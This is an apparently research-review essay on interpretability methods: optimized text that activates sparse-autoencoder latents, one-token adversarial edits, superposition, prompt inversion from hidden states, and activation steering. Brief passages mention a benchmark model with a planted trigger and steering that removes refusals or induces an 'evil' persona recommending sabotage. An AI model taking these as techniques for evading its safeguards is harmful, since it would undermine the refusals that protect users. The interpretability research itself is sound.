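These figures seem to cover only the 102 Gemma latents, because the appendix, which is limited to those latents, repeats every win rate in the main results except EPO's (95.9% instead of 95.1%). The mean activations need more caution than the win rates, which depend less on how activations are scaled. At least one natural example has a value of 35 on a scale where the best natural example should be 1, so the two measurements must differ in some way.

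The win rates show that the search works, but they are weak evidence that the strings reveal what the latents encode. EPO can also reach high scores along random directions, and *ContextBench* doesn't include random directions as a control. The two EPO variants had the greatest advantage on latents that respond to many related words. For these latents, the search has more triggers to pack into 36 tokens, and a natural sample can miss more of them. The result is therefore expected whether the strings reveal what the latents encode or only activate them strongly.

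### Two labels that the strings called into question

In *ContextBench*, the natural examples of one latent suggested that it responds mainly to recent celebrities. Text that EPO and its variants generated about famous people from the past activated it more strongly, so "famous people" may be a better label. The emphasis on recent celebrities could easily have come from the corpus, since web text mentions them far more often than most historical figures.

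But the search only shows that some strings with older names score higher. Other words in those strings might raise the activation, or the latent might respond to a few particular people. A fair test would use ordinary passages about famous and obscure people from both periods. If the latent encodes famous people, activations should be high for famous people from either period, but if it encodes recent celebrities, they should be high only for the recent famous people.

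The second latent's Neuronpedia label was misleading, because the latent mostly responds to the number "1". GPT-4o relied on the label and wrote text that activated the latent weakly, while EPO and its variants found specific inputs that activated it strongly. GPT-4o's attempt was a rough version of Huang and colleagues' test, because new, fluent text that fitted the label didn't activate the latent strongly.

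The new label is also unusually easy to test. A researcher could record the latent's activation on every "1" in a corpus, and on other digits and the word "one". This would show whether the latent responds to the digit everywhere or only in certain settings, such as numbered lists, and how much of its activity has nothing to do with "1". *ContextBench* presents both cases as signs that EPO could help write more precise labels, but it doesn't report testing either revised label on held-out natural text.

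### Shallow shortcuts

A search can also raise the score through a shortcut that the researchers didn't intend. *ContextBench* is meant to reward strings that give insight into how a model responds to text, not such shortcuts. The researchers read some of the outputs to screen out shortcuts, and the limits on cross-entropy help prevent them. The clearest examples in the paper come from a separate task in which the search rewrites one sentence of a short story to make a chosen word more likely to come next. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the word was "rash", meaning hasty. EPO wrote a garbled sentence containing "shingles" and "fever", which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense.

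In a sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the target word itself in 8, used a second meaning of the word in 1, and reversed the story's implication with a conjunction such as "however" in 1. GCG also inserted the target word in 8, and EPO-Assist did so in 2. A filter can easily remove inserted target words, but a second meaning is harder to classify. For example, "shingles" makes "rash" more likely by adding a medical context, which presumably has the same effect in natural text, but this doesn't show what makes the model call a policy hasty.

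Whether a shortcut gives insight therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know, and careful readers could disagree. Manual inspection can also miss shortcuts that a person doesn't recognize. Natural text provides a less subjective test for a latent. If the suspicious part of a string also raises the activation in ordinary passages, a description of the latent should include it, even if it looks odd.

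### ADAPT and unreliable gradients

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT because they found that existing searches often got stuck at low activations. ADAPT starts with three separate groups of strings rather than random tokens. It builds these strings by repeatedly adding tokens that the model considers likely and keeping the additions that activate the latent most. It then improves them by swapping tokens, using gradients to choose replacements in about half of the steps and the model's predictions in the rest. Each group keeps places for its best strings, so minor variants of one early success can't take over the whole search. The fluency penalty starts low and rises during the run, so it constrains the early search less.

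Across 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached higher activations than GCG on 70.4%, EPO on 78.6% and BEAST, a gradient-free search, on 84.0%. GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in *ContextBench*. These results are compatible because *ContextBench* discards strings outside its fluency range, which removes most of GCG's output, while Cardoso and colleagues count any string. They also gave GCG six independent attempts per latent but ran EPO with a single population.

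To test the gradients, they took saved strings from GCG's best and worst attempts on 50 latents and generated 128 one-token changes to each string. Half of the changes came from the 1,024 replacements that the gradient ranked highest, and half came from the model's own predictions. An accurate gradient would rank the changes that raised the activation near the top. Among the changes drawn from the gradient's top 1,024, those that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the ranks, although the top ranks contained a disproportionate share of the largest gains. Among the changes drawn from the model's predictions, many useful replacements had poor gradient ranks, and the worst-ranked ones were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

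The string that a gradient-based search returns depends partly on which tokens the gradient overlooked. If a latent responds to the layout of a list, GCG may undervalue the tokens that express that layout and return a string that activates the latent less strongly. A strange result is therefore evidence about the search as well as the latent. The starting point also affects the result. In 62% of comparisons, GCG reached a higher activation when it started from a string that the model had written than when it started from random tokens.

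Human raters found ADAPT's strings significantly easier to interpret than GCG's, but the two methods differ in several ways. ADAPT starts from text to which the model assigns high probability, so some of the strings' readability may come from the model's next-token predictions, as with learned priors for images. Running GCG from ADAPT's starting strings would show how much the rest of ADAPT contributes to readability.

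The rating scale also limits what the experiment can show about labels. The top score of 5 required a match with the latent's natural examples, and a string that showed the pattern in a different form, such as another language, got a 4. High ratings mean that optimized and natural text agree, which supports the evidence reading for those latents. But the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, and if a description was wrong and a string revealed the real trigger, as may have happened with latent 10681, raters would probably have given the string a low score. Cardoso and colleagues didn't report any revised labels, and they didn't test descriptions drawn from the strings on held-out natural text.

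### Why a fluency filter can't decide

Cardoso and colleagues found that fluency penalties didn't help GCG in their experiments. They suggest that fluency might matter less for latents than for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, because a jailbreak can succeed through several mechanisms, whereas a search on a latent specifies exactly which part of the model has to respond. But a string can still activate that part through different units in earlier layers, as synthetic images seem to do in InceptionV1.

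Fluency is also a poor guide to how a text activates a latent. *ContextBench* includes a small check of its fluency measure, cross-entropy, which agreed closely with five people's ratings of 80 passages from the story task (a rank correlation of 0.94). This is good evidence that cross-entropy tracks how natural those passages sound, but the check did not test whether natural-sounding text activates a latent for the usual reasons. In one of the benchmark's models with a planted trigger, "Japanese women embody and project strength and" produced the hidden behaviour, although it had no obvious connection with the trigger. The target there was the model's output, but the fluency penalty would not prevent a similar result for a latent.

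The range of 3 to 9 is also very permissive. At a cross-entropy of 9, the typical token has a probability of about 1 in 8,100. The "EX'd" string from Pythia, at 7.25, would probably pass. A stricter upper limit would exclude that string but also some genuine triggers, because code, lists and misspellings can be hard to predict. The lower limit may similarly exclude natural triggers for latents that respond to repetition, because those triggers may be too predictable.

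Gibberish can contain a latent's real trigger because the search doesn't require the surrounding tokens to make sense. Cardoso and colleagues ran ADAPT on pairs of latents and got "nearby Avenger/avenulla Rd Avengers is bits" for a pair in which one latent responds to Marvel films and the other to words like "bit" and "little". Anyone who has seen natural examples that activate these latents can pick out "Avengers" and "bits", and deleting those words could confirm that they produce the activations. For a latent without a reliable description, a reader wouldn't know which words to pick, and "Rd" might look as important as "Avengers".

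Optimized strings are better used to suggest labels, which can then be tested by how well they help predict the feature's activations. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) optimizes the label itself, using gradients to find the one that best allows a language model to predict which tokens activate a feature. A label that describes one extreme input but fits little else would score poorly, as long as the text includes enough ordinary examples.

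For each latent in *ContextBench*, a researcher could write one label from natural examples, one from optimized strings and one from both, then compare how well the labels predict the latent's activations on new passages. These passages should cover the latent's whole range of activations and include text that fits each label but hasn't yet been run through the model. EleutherAI, an open research group, estimates that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents automatically with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300. At that rate, three labels for each of the 205 latents would cost less than a dollar, excluding the cost of testing them.

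## Single-token changes that switch a latent on

The strings in *ContextBench* were 36 tokens long, so the search could combine many triggers. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) limits the search to changing one token of an ordinary text. The other words stay the same, so a reader can usually tell whether the latent's concept is present. If changing one word in a business headline switches on a latent labelled "sports", the label is wrong for that headline, unless the new word refers to sport.

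### Replacing or adding a token

Li and colleagues started with pairs of unrelated texts. Their four datasets paired harmful requests with harmless questions, business headlines with sports headlines, positive film reviews with negative ones, and sentences about art with sentences about science. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of about 16,000 to 131,000 latents. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the latents at the end of this phrase, where the model should be about to name the topic.

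The researchers chose five latents that were highly active on the second text and inactive on the first, then used a version of GCG to look for a one-token change to the first text that would switch them on. The search could replace a token or add one at the end. It succeeded if the latent's activation rose above zero. They ran a separate search for each position and averaged the success rates. They also tried to switch off latents that were active on the first text.

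In the main experiment, which used Gemma 2 9B and the harmful requests, the search manipulated over 60% of the selected latents, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. The other models and datasets gave similar results.

One of the business headlines was "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut". Replacing "bounce" with "estate" moved latent 2109 from 9,715th to 9th among all latents ranked by activation. It ranks 3rd on the paired sports headline, "Owners Seek Best Ballpark Deal for Expos". Li and colleagues count this as a successful attack because they assume that changing one token changes a text's meaning only slightly, but one word can introduce a new topic. They don't say what latent 2109 responds to, and if it responds to property or ownership, its activation was correct. Testing it on ordinary headlines about property and about baseball would help show whether it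 does.

The search consistently failed to switch on the latents with the lowest scores on the first text. Li and colleagues suspect that most of these latents are dead, meaning that no input activates them. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues found prompts that activated many latents for which no activating text had been recorded, so a latent that doesn't respond to a one-token change isn't necessarily dead. The lowest-scoring latents also need the largest change to become active.

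The researchers also tested ordinary edits by having GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. None of the selected latents switched on or off. The result is very weak evidence about switching latents on, because that part of the test used only the lowest-scoring latents, which the search couldn't switch on either.

The comparison between synonyms and the search is more informative for switching latents off, where synonyms never worked and the search usually did. But the search could try up to 1,000 candidates and keep the best, whereas the synonym result is an average over 50. Testing random replacement tokens on the same latents as the search would show whether switching a latent takes a carefully chosen token or just an odd one. Synonyms did replace about 30% of the wider set of active latents.

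### What the probes show

Li and colleagues conclude that their changes mislead the SAE without substantially altering the model's own activations. Their main evidence comes from *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. For each dataset and model, they trained a probe to detect the original topic or tone, such as business. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on unmodified test texts. They then ran each probe on 600 modified texts and counted how often it missed the property. Misses rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, with the largest increase for positive film reviews in Gemma 2 2B.

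So the original topic survived the change, but the model may also have represented a new one. Someone who reads "Google shares estate up 18" can tell that it is a business headline and still think of property.

The activation must have changed, because the SAE computes its latents from the activation alone. Suppose a latent's score is 2 below the level at which it switches on, and its encoder direction has length 1. The activation then has to move by at least 2 along that direction. If the activation has length 100, the change can be as small as 2%, and it won't affect the output of a probe whose direction is at right angles to the encoder's. The probe result is therefore compatible with a small but real change in what the model represents.

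To test whether the model represents the new topic, a researcher could train a second probe on the concept that the latent should track. The training set would need texts with the original topic, the new one, both and neither, because a probe trained only on business and sports headlines might learn to choose between them, and could assign a headline containing both to either topic. The researcher would then run the second probe on the modified texts that switched the latent on. If the probe detected the new concept, the latent would probably be tracking something that the model represents. If the probe could detect the concept in ordinary mixed texts but not in the modified ones, the error would more likely come from the SAE.

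A probe also reads a direction, so it could be wrong for the same reason as the SAE's encoder. The model's output provides another check. Li and colleagues read some of the models' completions of "The previous sentence is about" and found that the completions rarely reflected the inserted token. This suggests that the new topic seldom affected the output, but they describe the check as a manual review and don't give a count. A stricter test would be to subtract the latent's contribution from the activation and check whether the completion changes.

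### How small overlaps add up

A latent could switch on without its concept because of *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so a feature's score partly depends on which other features are active. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the score of feature $j$ as

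$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v_j$ is the feature's direction (with length 1) and $a_j$ is how strongly the feature itself is present. The sum is the *interference* from all the other features.

Suppose feature $j$ is absent, so $a_j = 0$, and 40 other features are present with strength 1. Each has an overlap of +0.05 or −0.05 with $v_j$. If the signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel, and the interference is typically about $\pm 0.05 \times \sqrt{40} \approx \pm 0.32$. If all the overlaps are positive, the interference is $40 \times 0.05 = 2$. With a bias of −1, the feature's activation is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain that a network can learn such a bias to suppress ordinary interference, but an attack can align enough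 small overlaps to overcome it.

An SAE's encoder can cancel some overlaps, as in the earlier example with two latents, but not all of them. The SAE that Li and colleagues used for Llama 3 8B has about 131,000 latents, while the model's activations have 4,096 dimensions. An encoder direction can be at right angles to at most 4,095 independent directions.

The best evidence that attacks exploit interference comes from small artificial networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that as superposition formed, such networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack. Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could recompute the correct answer after any change to the input. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one, so every success was an exploit by definition. The attacks found by search closely matched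 those predicted from the overlaps (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

Results for image classifiers are less clear-cut. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the class outputs to force the classes to overlap more. With ten classes, the overlaps strongly predicted how an attack affected the other classes when this layer had two dimensions (correlation of 0.89), but only weakly when it had ten (0.16). Yet accuracy under attack stayed between 11.5% and 13.8% at every width. Interference in that layer influenced the form of the attacks, but the attacks didn't depend on it, which fits the paper's claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of vulnerability.

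An exploit shared by two models would undermine the second-model test, and the toy networks also show when this can happen. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts and tried attacks made for one network on another. Only 5% of the attacks succeeded when the parts of the input varied independently, but 98% succeeded when strong correlations in the data led the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way.

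Li and colleagues didn't test whether interference explains their results. For interference to explain them, a single token would probably have to affect many features at once, which seems possible. In a related experiment, they searched for the one-token change that most altered the whole set of active latents, and only 20% to 30% of the original latents remained in the set.

### More latents for text with typos

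Unusual text can activate extra latents even when nobody has optimized it. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a misspelling couldn't change how a word split into tokens. The researchers then added typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or changing the capitalization. When every word had a typo, on average nearly 30% more of the SAE's latents were active at some point in the text than in the clean version.

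Typos also increased the number of active latents in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. When 5% of the words in multiple-choice exam questions had typos, the model's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%.

Counting the extra latents can't establish that they are "spurious concepts", as Suresh and colleagues describe them. A text full of typos has properties that the clean version lacks, such as misspellings and capitals in the middle of words. Llama has almost certainly encountered both in training, and some of the extra latents may track them correctly. The increase could also come from the SAE. If it learned to reconstruct activations from clean text, it may need more latents to reconstruct unfamiliar ones, whatever the model represents. Training another SAE on text that includes typos would help separate these explanations. If the increase mostly disappeared, that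 would suggest it came more from the first SAE's training data than from the model's response to typos.

The paper offers some evidence that these internal changes affect the model's answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama so that error-filled speech transcripts produced latent activations closer to those for clean text. Llama's rate of exactly correct answers rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts. But it also rose from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean text, so the training may have improved question answering generally rather than fixed a problem specific to errors.

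These results mean that an optimized string activating a latent is weaker evidence of what the latent encodes than it might seem. Gibberish may activate many latents simply because it is unusual. A useful baseline would be how often the same latent activates on other odd text, such as random tokens or badly misspelled sentences.

### The SAE, the model or the label

When a latent switches on unexpectedly, its label is the easiest thing to check. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia labels as responding to third-person singular verbs. New sentences written to fit this label don't activate it, and the paper finds that it responds to "Hates" in film titles. Adding "Hates" to a film title could therefore switch the latent on when adding other verbs wouldn't. This would puzzle anyone who trusted the label, even though the model and the SAE would be working normally.

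*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests whether latents that seem to respond to reasoning actually encode it. It finds the tokens that activate each latent most in reasoning text, then inserts a few of them, as single words or short phrases, into text that contains no reasoning. A large rise in activation would suggest that the latent responds to particular words rather than to reasoning. Because the inserted tokens come from natural examples, a label that fails this test is easier to interpret than one that fails on a token found by search.

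Li and colleagues' examples suggest that some labels leave out the context. They selected a latent from Neuronpedia that is active on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In one sentence, a man who "was stabbed several times" later hurls a radio against a post. Changing "several" to "Mesozoic" switched the latent off at the unchanged word "hurled". The latent was also active at "radio" and "post" in the original sentence, so a list of verbs does not fully describe it. It may activate only in a coherent account of a violent event, or "Mesozoic" may suppress it through interference. Replacing "several" with ordinary alternatives such as "three" or "many", and with other words that make no sense there, would help distinguish these explanations.

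Sometimes the latent itself is unreliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated new texts similar to those that activate a latent and found that many interpretable latents often failed to respond. On average, latents in larger SAEs responded less consistently. Some of the latents that Li and colleagues switched off may therefore have been inconsistent to begin with, although the most active ones stayed on after the synonym replacements.

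The odd token may also change what the model represents, in which case the latent accurately reflects that change. In a preliminary experiment with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, Stevinson and colleagues took attacked images that had all fooled the model and replaced its activations for them with an SAE's reconstructions. CLIP still classified only 1% to 2% of the images correctly when the replacement was made at three of the layers tested, and 11% at a fourth, so the SAE's latents had preserved most of whatever misled the model. Those attacks targeted the model's answer, however. Li and colleagues targeted the latents, so their changes need not have affected anything the model uses.

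A one-token change might also switch a latent on without anything being faulty. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a latent that separates a concept from everything else in a dataset and one that closely fits the concept across all possible activations. A standard latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. This boundary can separate the concept perfectly within the dataset even if the active side also includes large "blank regions" that contain no data. A one-token change could move the activation into such a region, much as Nguyen and colleagues' images ended up far from any photograph but still well inside a class.

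In that case, the label would describe ordinary text correctly, and the odd sentence would show only that the label doesn't hold for every possible input. Researchers could keep the label, but they shouldn't use it to interpret optimized strings.

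## Text that reproduces a whole hidden state

Most of the searches so far targeted a single number, such as the activation of one neuron or latent. A researcher can instead search for text that reproduces the whole vector a model computes at a token, called the token's *hidden state*. If the state came from a prompt, that prompt is the right answer.

A vector can narrow down the input text much further than a single score can, because a score has far fewer possible values. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens can form about $2.6 \times 10^{56}$ strings of twelve tokens, but a 32-bit score has at most $2^{32}$ values, or about 4.3 billion, so at least $6 \times 10^{46}$ strings must share the same score. Even if we count only ordinary text, using the typical probability of 1 in 40 per token that Thompson and colleagues measured on the Pile, there are roughly $40^{12} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{19}$ strings of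 this length, or about 4 billion for every possible score.

A hidden state in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers. At 32 bits each, they allow about $10^{7398}$ different states, but there are only about $10^{4814}$ possible prompts of 1,024 tokens, the longest GPT-2 can take. Six of these numbers would be enough to give every twelve-token prompt a different set of values.

A feature is supposed to group inputs, so it isn't a defect that many strings share a score. A perfect refusal detector would give every refusal the same score. The count only means that one string is a tiny sample of the strings with its score. It also doesn't prove that a hidden state identifies its prompt, because a network could have enough possible states to give every string its own and still give many strings the same one.

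### Why two prompts almost never share a state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens in standard language models. Their theorem concerns the final hidden state at a prompt's last token, written $r(s; \theta)$ for prompt $s$ and weights $\theta$. The argument has five steps:

1. For two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, let $h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$. The prompts collide when $h(\theta) = 0$.
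2. Every component of the model is *real-analytic* in the weights, meaning that it equals a power series near each point, so $h$ is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane.
3. $h$ isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts. If the last tokens differ, it's enough to switch off everything except the embeddings. If the first difference comes earlier, one attention head can copy information from that position.
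4. Training starts from random weights, and a random draw from a continuous distribution lands in a set with no volume with probability zero.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result covers all pairs of them at once. It assumes smooth activation functions, such as GPT-2's GELU, and weights that nobody has set by hand, because someone could easily create a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding.

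The proof also treats the weights and states as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so two states that differ in theory could round to the same values. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for such collisions. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia, web text, the Pile and computer code, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, far above their collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. They then added every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and again found no collisions.

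These tests would be more convincing if they had included optimized strings. Sampled prompts provide little evidence about inputs that only a search would find, and the second test varied only the final token. A stricter test would start from two prompts and swap tokens in both to bring their hidden states as close together as possible.

### Recovering the prompt

The prompt is unique but hard to find, since nobody can try $10^{56}$ strings. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, avoids this search by using the states at every position in one layer. In these models, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so SIPIT can try tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first state, keep that token, and move on to the second position. Recovering twelve tokens takes at most $12 \times 50{,}257 = 603{,}084$ trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to try likely tokens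 first.

It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and ten consisted of random tokens. The correct output for those ten was gibberish, so strange text doesn't indicate failure when the target is a whole sequence of states. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt.

According to the theorem, the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from that state to future work. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert the last token's state into inputs for a second language model, which then tried to reconstruct the text. It recovered about half of the tokens in 16-token passages from Wikipedia. When Llama 3.1 8B both produced the state and reconstructed the text, the word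 overlap with the original was 0.48, and a judge model rated the match in topic 0.91 out of 1. As passages got longer, the accuracy of the wording fell more than the accuracy of the meaning. The exact words may depend on differences between states that are too small for a decoder to learn to detect.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a gradual search on GPT-2 Small, again using the states at every position. For each position, they optimized a free vector in the embedding space until it nearly reproduced the target state. They then ran the model on the tokens nearest to this vector, starting with the closest, and kept the first whose state matched the target. If none matched, they kept the nearest token.

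They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly when they checked up to 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% when they checked up to 10,000. They attribute the improvement to checking more candidates, but the second setting also allowed 2,000 optimization steps instead of 1,000, and the two samples contained 450 and 200 prompts. In a separate comparison that kept the limit at 2,000 candidates, 2,000 steps gave about 84%, so the longer search may account for around half of the gain. When both settings were tested on the same 100 prompts, they recovered 73% and 96%, while SIPIT recovered all of them and was at least 27 times faster.

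The failures were mostly common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. In 417 of the 542 errors, the correct token began with a space, which in GPT-2 usually marks the start of a word. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of common function words lie close together, so a small error in the optimized vector is enough to select the wrong one. That is plausible, but common words would top a list of errors even if every token failed equally often, because they appear most often. Dividing each word's errors by its number of appearances would show how much harder it is to recover.

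The mismatch between the recovered text's hidden states and the target states can also reveal errors in the search. When every token was right, the recovered text reproduced the target states almost perfectly. After a wrong token, the accumulated mismatch was eventually about ten billion times larger. A search for a high score has no such check. Some of Thompson and colleagues' runs on the "for example" neuron stopped far below the best one, and the weaker strings gave no sign that better ones existed.

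### What the original prompt doesn't explain

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that last-token states faithfully encode the full input. This is right in the sense of "encode" that their theorem supports, and it is useful in practice. If a classifier can't predict some property of the prompt from a state, the information isn't missing. But in this sense a state encodes everything about its prompt, including the number of vowels in it. Recovering the prompt doesn't tell a researcher which of these properties the model uses.

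The guarantee also depends on an exact match with a real prompt. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that an arbitrary input built to approximate a model's output need not resemble the original input.

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, make use of near matches. They define the content of an activation by the set of inputs that produce almost the same activation:

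$$B = \{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\}$$

Here $z$ is the activation to be explained, $f(x)$ is the activation that input $x$ produces at the same place in the model, $D$ is a distance measure, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. The content is whatever the inputs in $B$ have in common, and properties that vary freely among them have little effect on the activation.

Listing every input that produces a similar activation is usually impossible, so the method trains a second model to generate inputs from an activation, with some randomness for variety. It then runs each generated input through the original model to measure how far the resulting activation is from the target. Because of this check, a bad generator can miss inputs that qualify but can't add ones that don't.

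One of their test models counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because "v" appears eight times before the bar. In one case they examined, the letter to count was "g" and the answer was 3. After the first layer, the inputs within the threshold all had "g" as the letter to count and contained it three times. In the next layer, at the colon, the count was still three, but the letter could be "c" or "m" instead. The model had moved the count to the colon, where it gives its answer, and largely dropped the letter. The original prompt alone would not have revealed this, because it has "g" as the letter to count whichever layer is examined.

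Another model adds three-digit numbers. For "982+347", the inputs closest to its state at the plus sign nearly all began with 98, which suggests that the state encodes the first two digits. But no two states at that point differed by more than 0.0184, well below the usual threshold of 0.1, and replacing the state with its average over many sums hardly changed the model's answers. The model therefore made almost no use of the digits in this state, even though they could be recovered from it.

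The same method explained every mistake the model made on the first digit of the answer. The state from which the model predicts that digit contained the hundreds digits and whether the tens digits produce a carry, but not reliably whether the ones digits do. Replacing activations with those from other sums confirmed which parts of the network passed the digits along.

Researchers have some freedom in choosing the threshold. For "550+737", a strict threshold gives inputs with 5 and 7 as the hundreds digits in that order. A looser one allows either order, and a still looser one requires only that one of the digits is 5. Huang, Panwar and colleagues argue that these answers agree and differ only in detail. That seems fair for this example, but they also say that they adjust the threshold until they can read a coherent concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators readily saw patterns in BERT's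 top sentences, so it would be safer to set the threshold by how far an activation can move before the model's output changes.

The distance measure is a further weakness because it treats all directions alike, even though later layers may be sensitive to a small change in one direction and unaffected by a large change in another. The set is also limited to the kinds of input the generator has learned to write. The method was used to study how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its results differed from those of earlier researchers on only 3 of the 26 attention heads they had identified, but the generator had trained only on sentences of this type, so it would be unlikely to write anything like "for EX'd example".

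The definition also applies to single scores. For the "for example" neuron, the set could contain every string that scores within 0.1 of 7.34. An optimized string is only one member of the set, and it doesn't show which of its properties the other members share. Sixty independent searches give a better idea of the set, though each search is more likely to find strings that are easy to reach by swapping tokens.

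### States that no prompt produces

Researchers can also change a hidden state directly to alter the model's behaviour. In *activation steering*, they add a vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the state at every token. The vector is usually the average state on texts that show some property minus the average on texts that don't.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt can produce the steered state naturally, under assumptions similar to those of Nikolaou and colleagues. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's window, so their states are isolated points in a continuous space, and shifting one point by a vector has probability zero of landing exactly on another. The result holds for random vectors and for differences between average activations. Someone could pick a vector that makes one steered state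 match a natural one, but the states at the next token would then almost surely differ.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only exact matches. Adding random noise of one part in a billion to a hidden state would also produce a state that no prompt produces, but it would not noticeably change the model's behaviour. The practical question is how close a prompt can get, which Mishra and colleagues leave open.

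Some evidence comes from experiments on three small chat models with two kinds of steering, one that stops the model refusing requests and one that gives it an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. SIPIT recovered the prompts from the unsteered states, but with the steered states it failed at the first token every time because no token in the vocabulary came close to a match.

Mishra and colleagues then took the nearest token at each position anyway. In most cases this gave back the original prompt exactly, and in the rest the text differed only slightly. When asked how to get ahead quickly in a career, the unsteered model recommended setting clear goals, while the steered model recommended sabotaging people. The nearest text to the steered states was the original question, word for word, and it produced the ordinary advice about goals, so the text did not capture the change made by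 steering.

This happened even with strong steering, and a little geometry suggests why. Let $r$ be the natural state for the original token and $r'$ the state for some other token. The squared distance from the steered state to $r'$ is

$$\lVert r + \lambda v - r' \rVert^2 = \lVert r - r' \rVert^2 + \lambda^2 \lVert v \rVert^2 + 2\lambda\, v \cdot (r - r')$$

The squared distance to $r$ is $\lambda^2 \lVert v \rVert^2$. If the states for different tokens hardly differ along $v$, the last term is close to zero, and the original token remains the nearest however large $\lambda$ is. The steering moves the state away from all the tokens by about the same amount, so it can't be detected from a list of nearest tokens.

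A search for text that scores high along $v$ avoids this problem because it ignores the rest of the state. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran such searches along directions that were also differences between averages, and a judge could usually name the concept from the text. Searches reach high scores along random directions too. But when a researcher already knows that adding a vector changes the model's behaviour, the score isolates the part of the state that needs explaining.

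The nearest-token test is also limited to prompts of the same length as the original and builds them one token at a time from the left, so it can't find a longer prompt whose earlier text puts the model in a similar state. Mishra and colleagues partly addressed this by putting examples of the steered behaviour before the prompt. With enough examples, the model stopped refusing, as it had under steering, but its states were further from the steered ones than they had been without examples.

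A fuller test would first measure how close a prompt's hidden state must be to the steered state to produce the same behaviour. Researchers could add random errors of increasing size to the steered states and find the size at which the steered behaviour disappears. They could then search for prompts of any length whose states differ from the steered states by less than that. A successful prompt would be a usable description of the steered state, even though the theorem rules out an exact match.

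## Gibberish prompts that carry usable meaning

An optimized input can look wrong or meaningless to a person and still contain information that a network uses in the ordinary way. The best-known evidence comes from images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, altered each one slightly so that a trained network put it in a different class, and relabelled it with that wrong class. A picture that still looked like a cat might now be labelled "deer".

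They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. When they had chosen the wrong classes at random, the new network got about 63% right, compared with about 95% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. When the wrong class was always the next one on the list, so that every cat was labeled a deer, the new network got about 44% right. A network that had learned from what people see in these images would have called real cats deer. So the slight alterations must have contained patterns that people can't see but that also help to identify deer in ordinary photographs.

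This supports the evidence reading for inputs that look like pure exploits. But Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, a reply published in the journal Distill, built alterations that carry little usable meaning. He searched for alterations that fooled one network but not a group of others trained for the same task. The resulting images didn't fool other networks, and a new network trained on them with the wrong labels learned almost nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Interference between features could be one source of such alterations.

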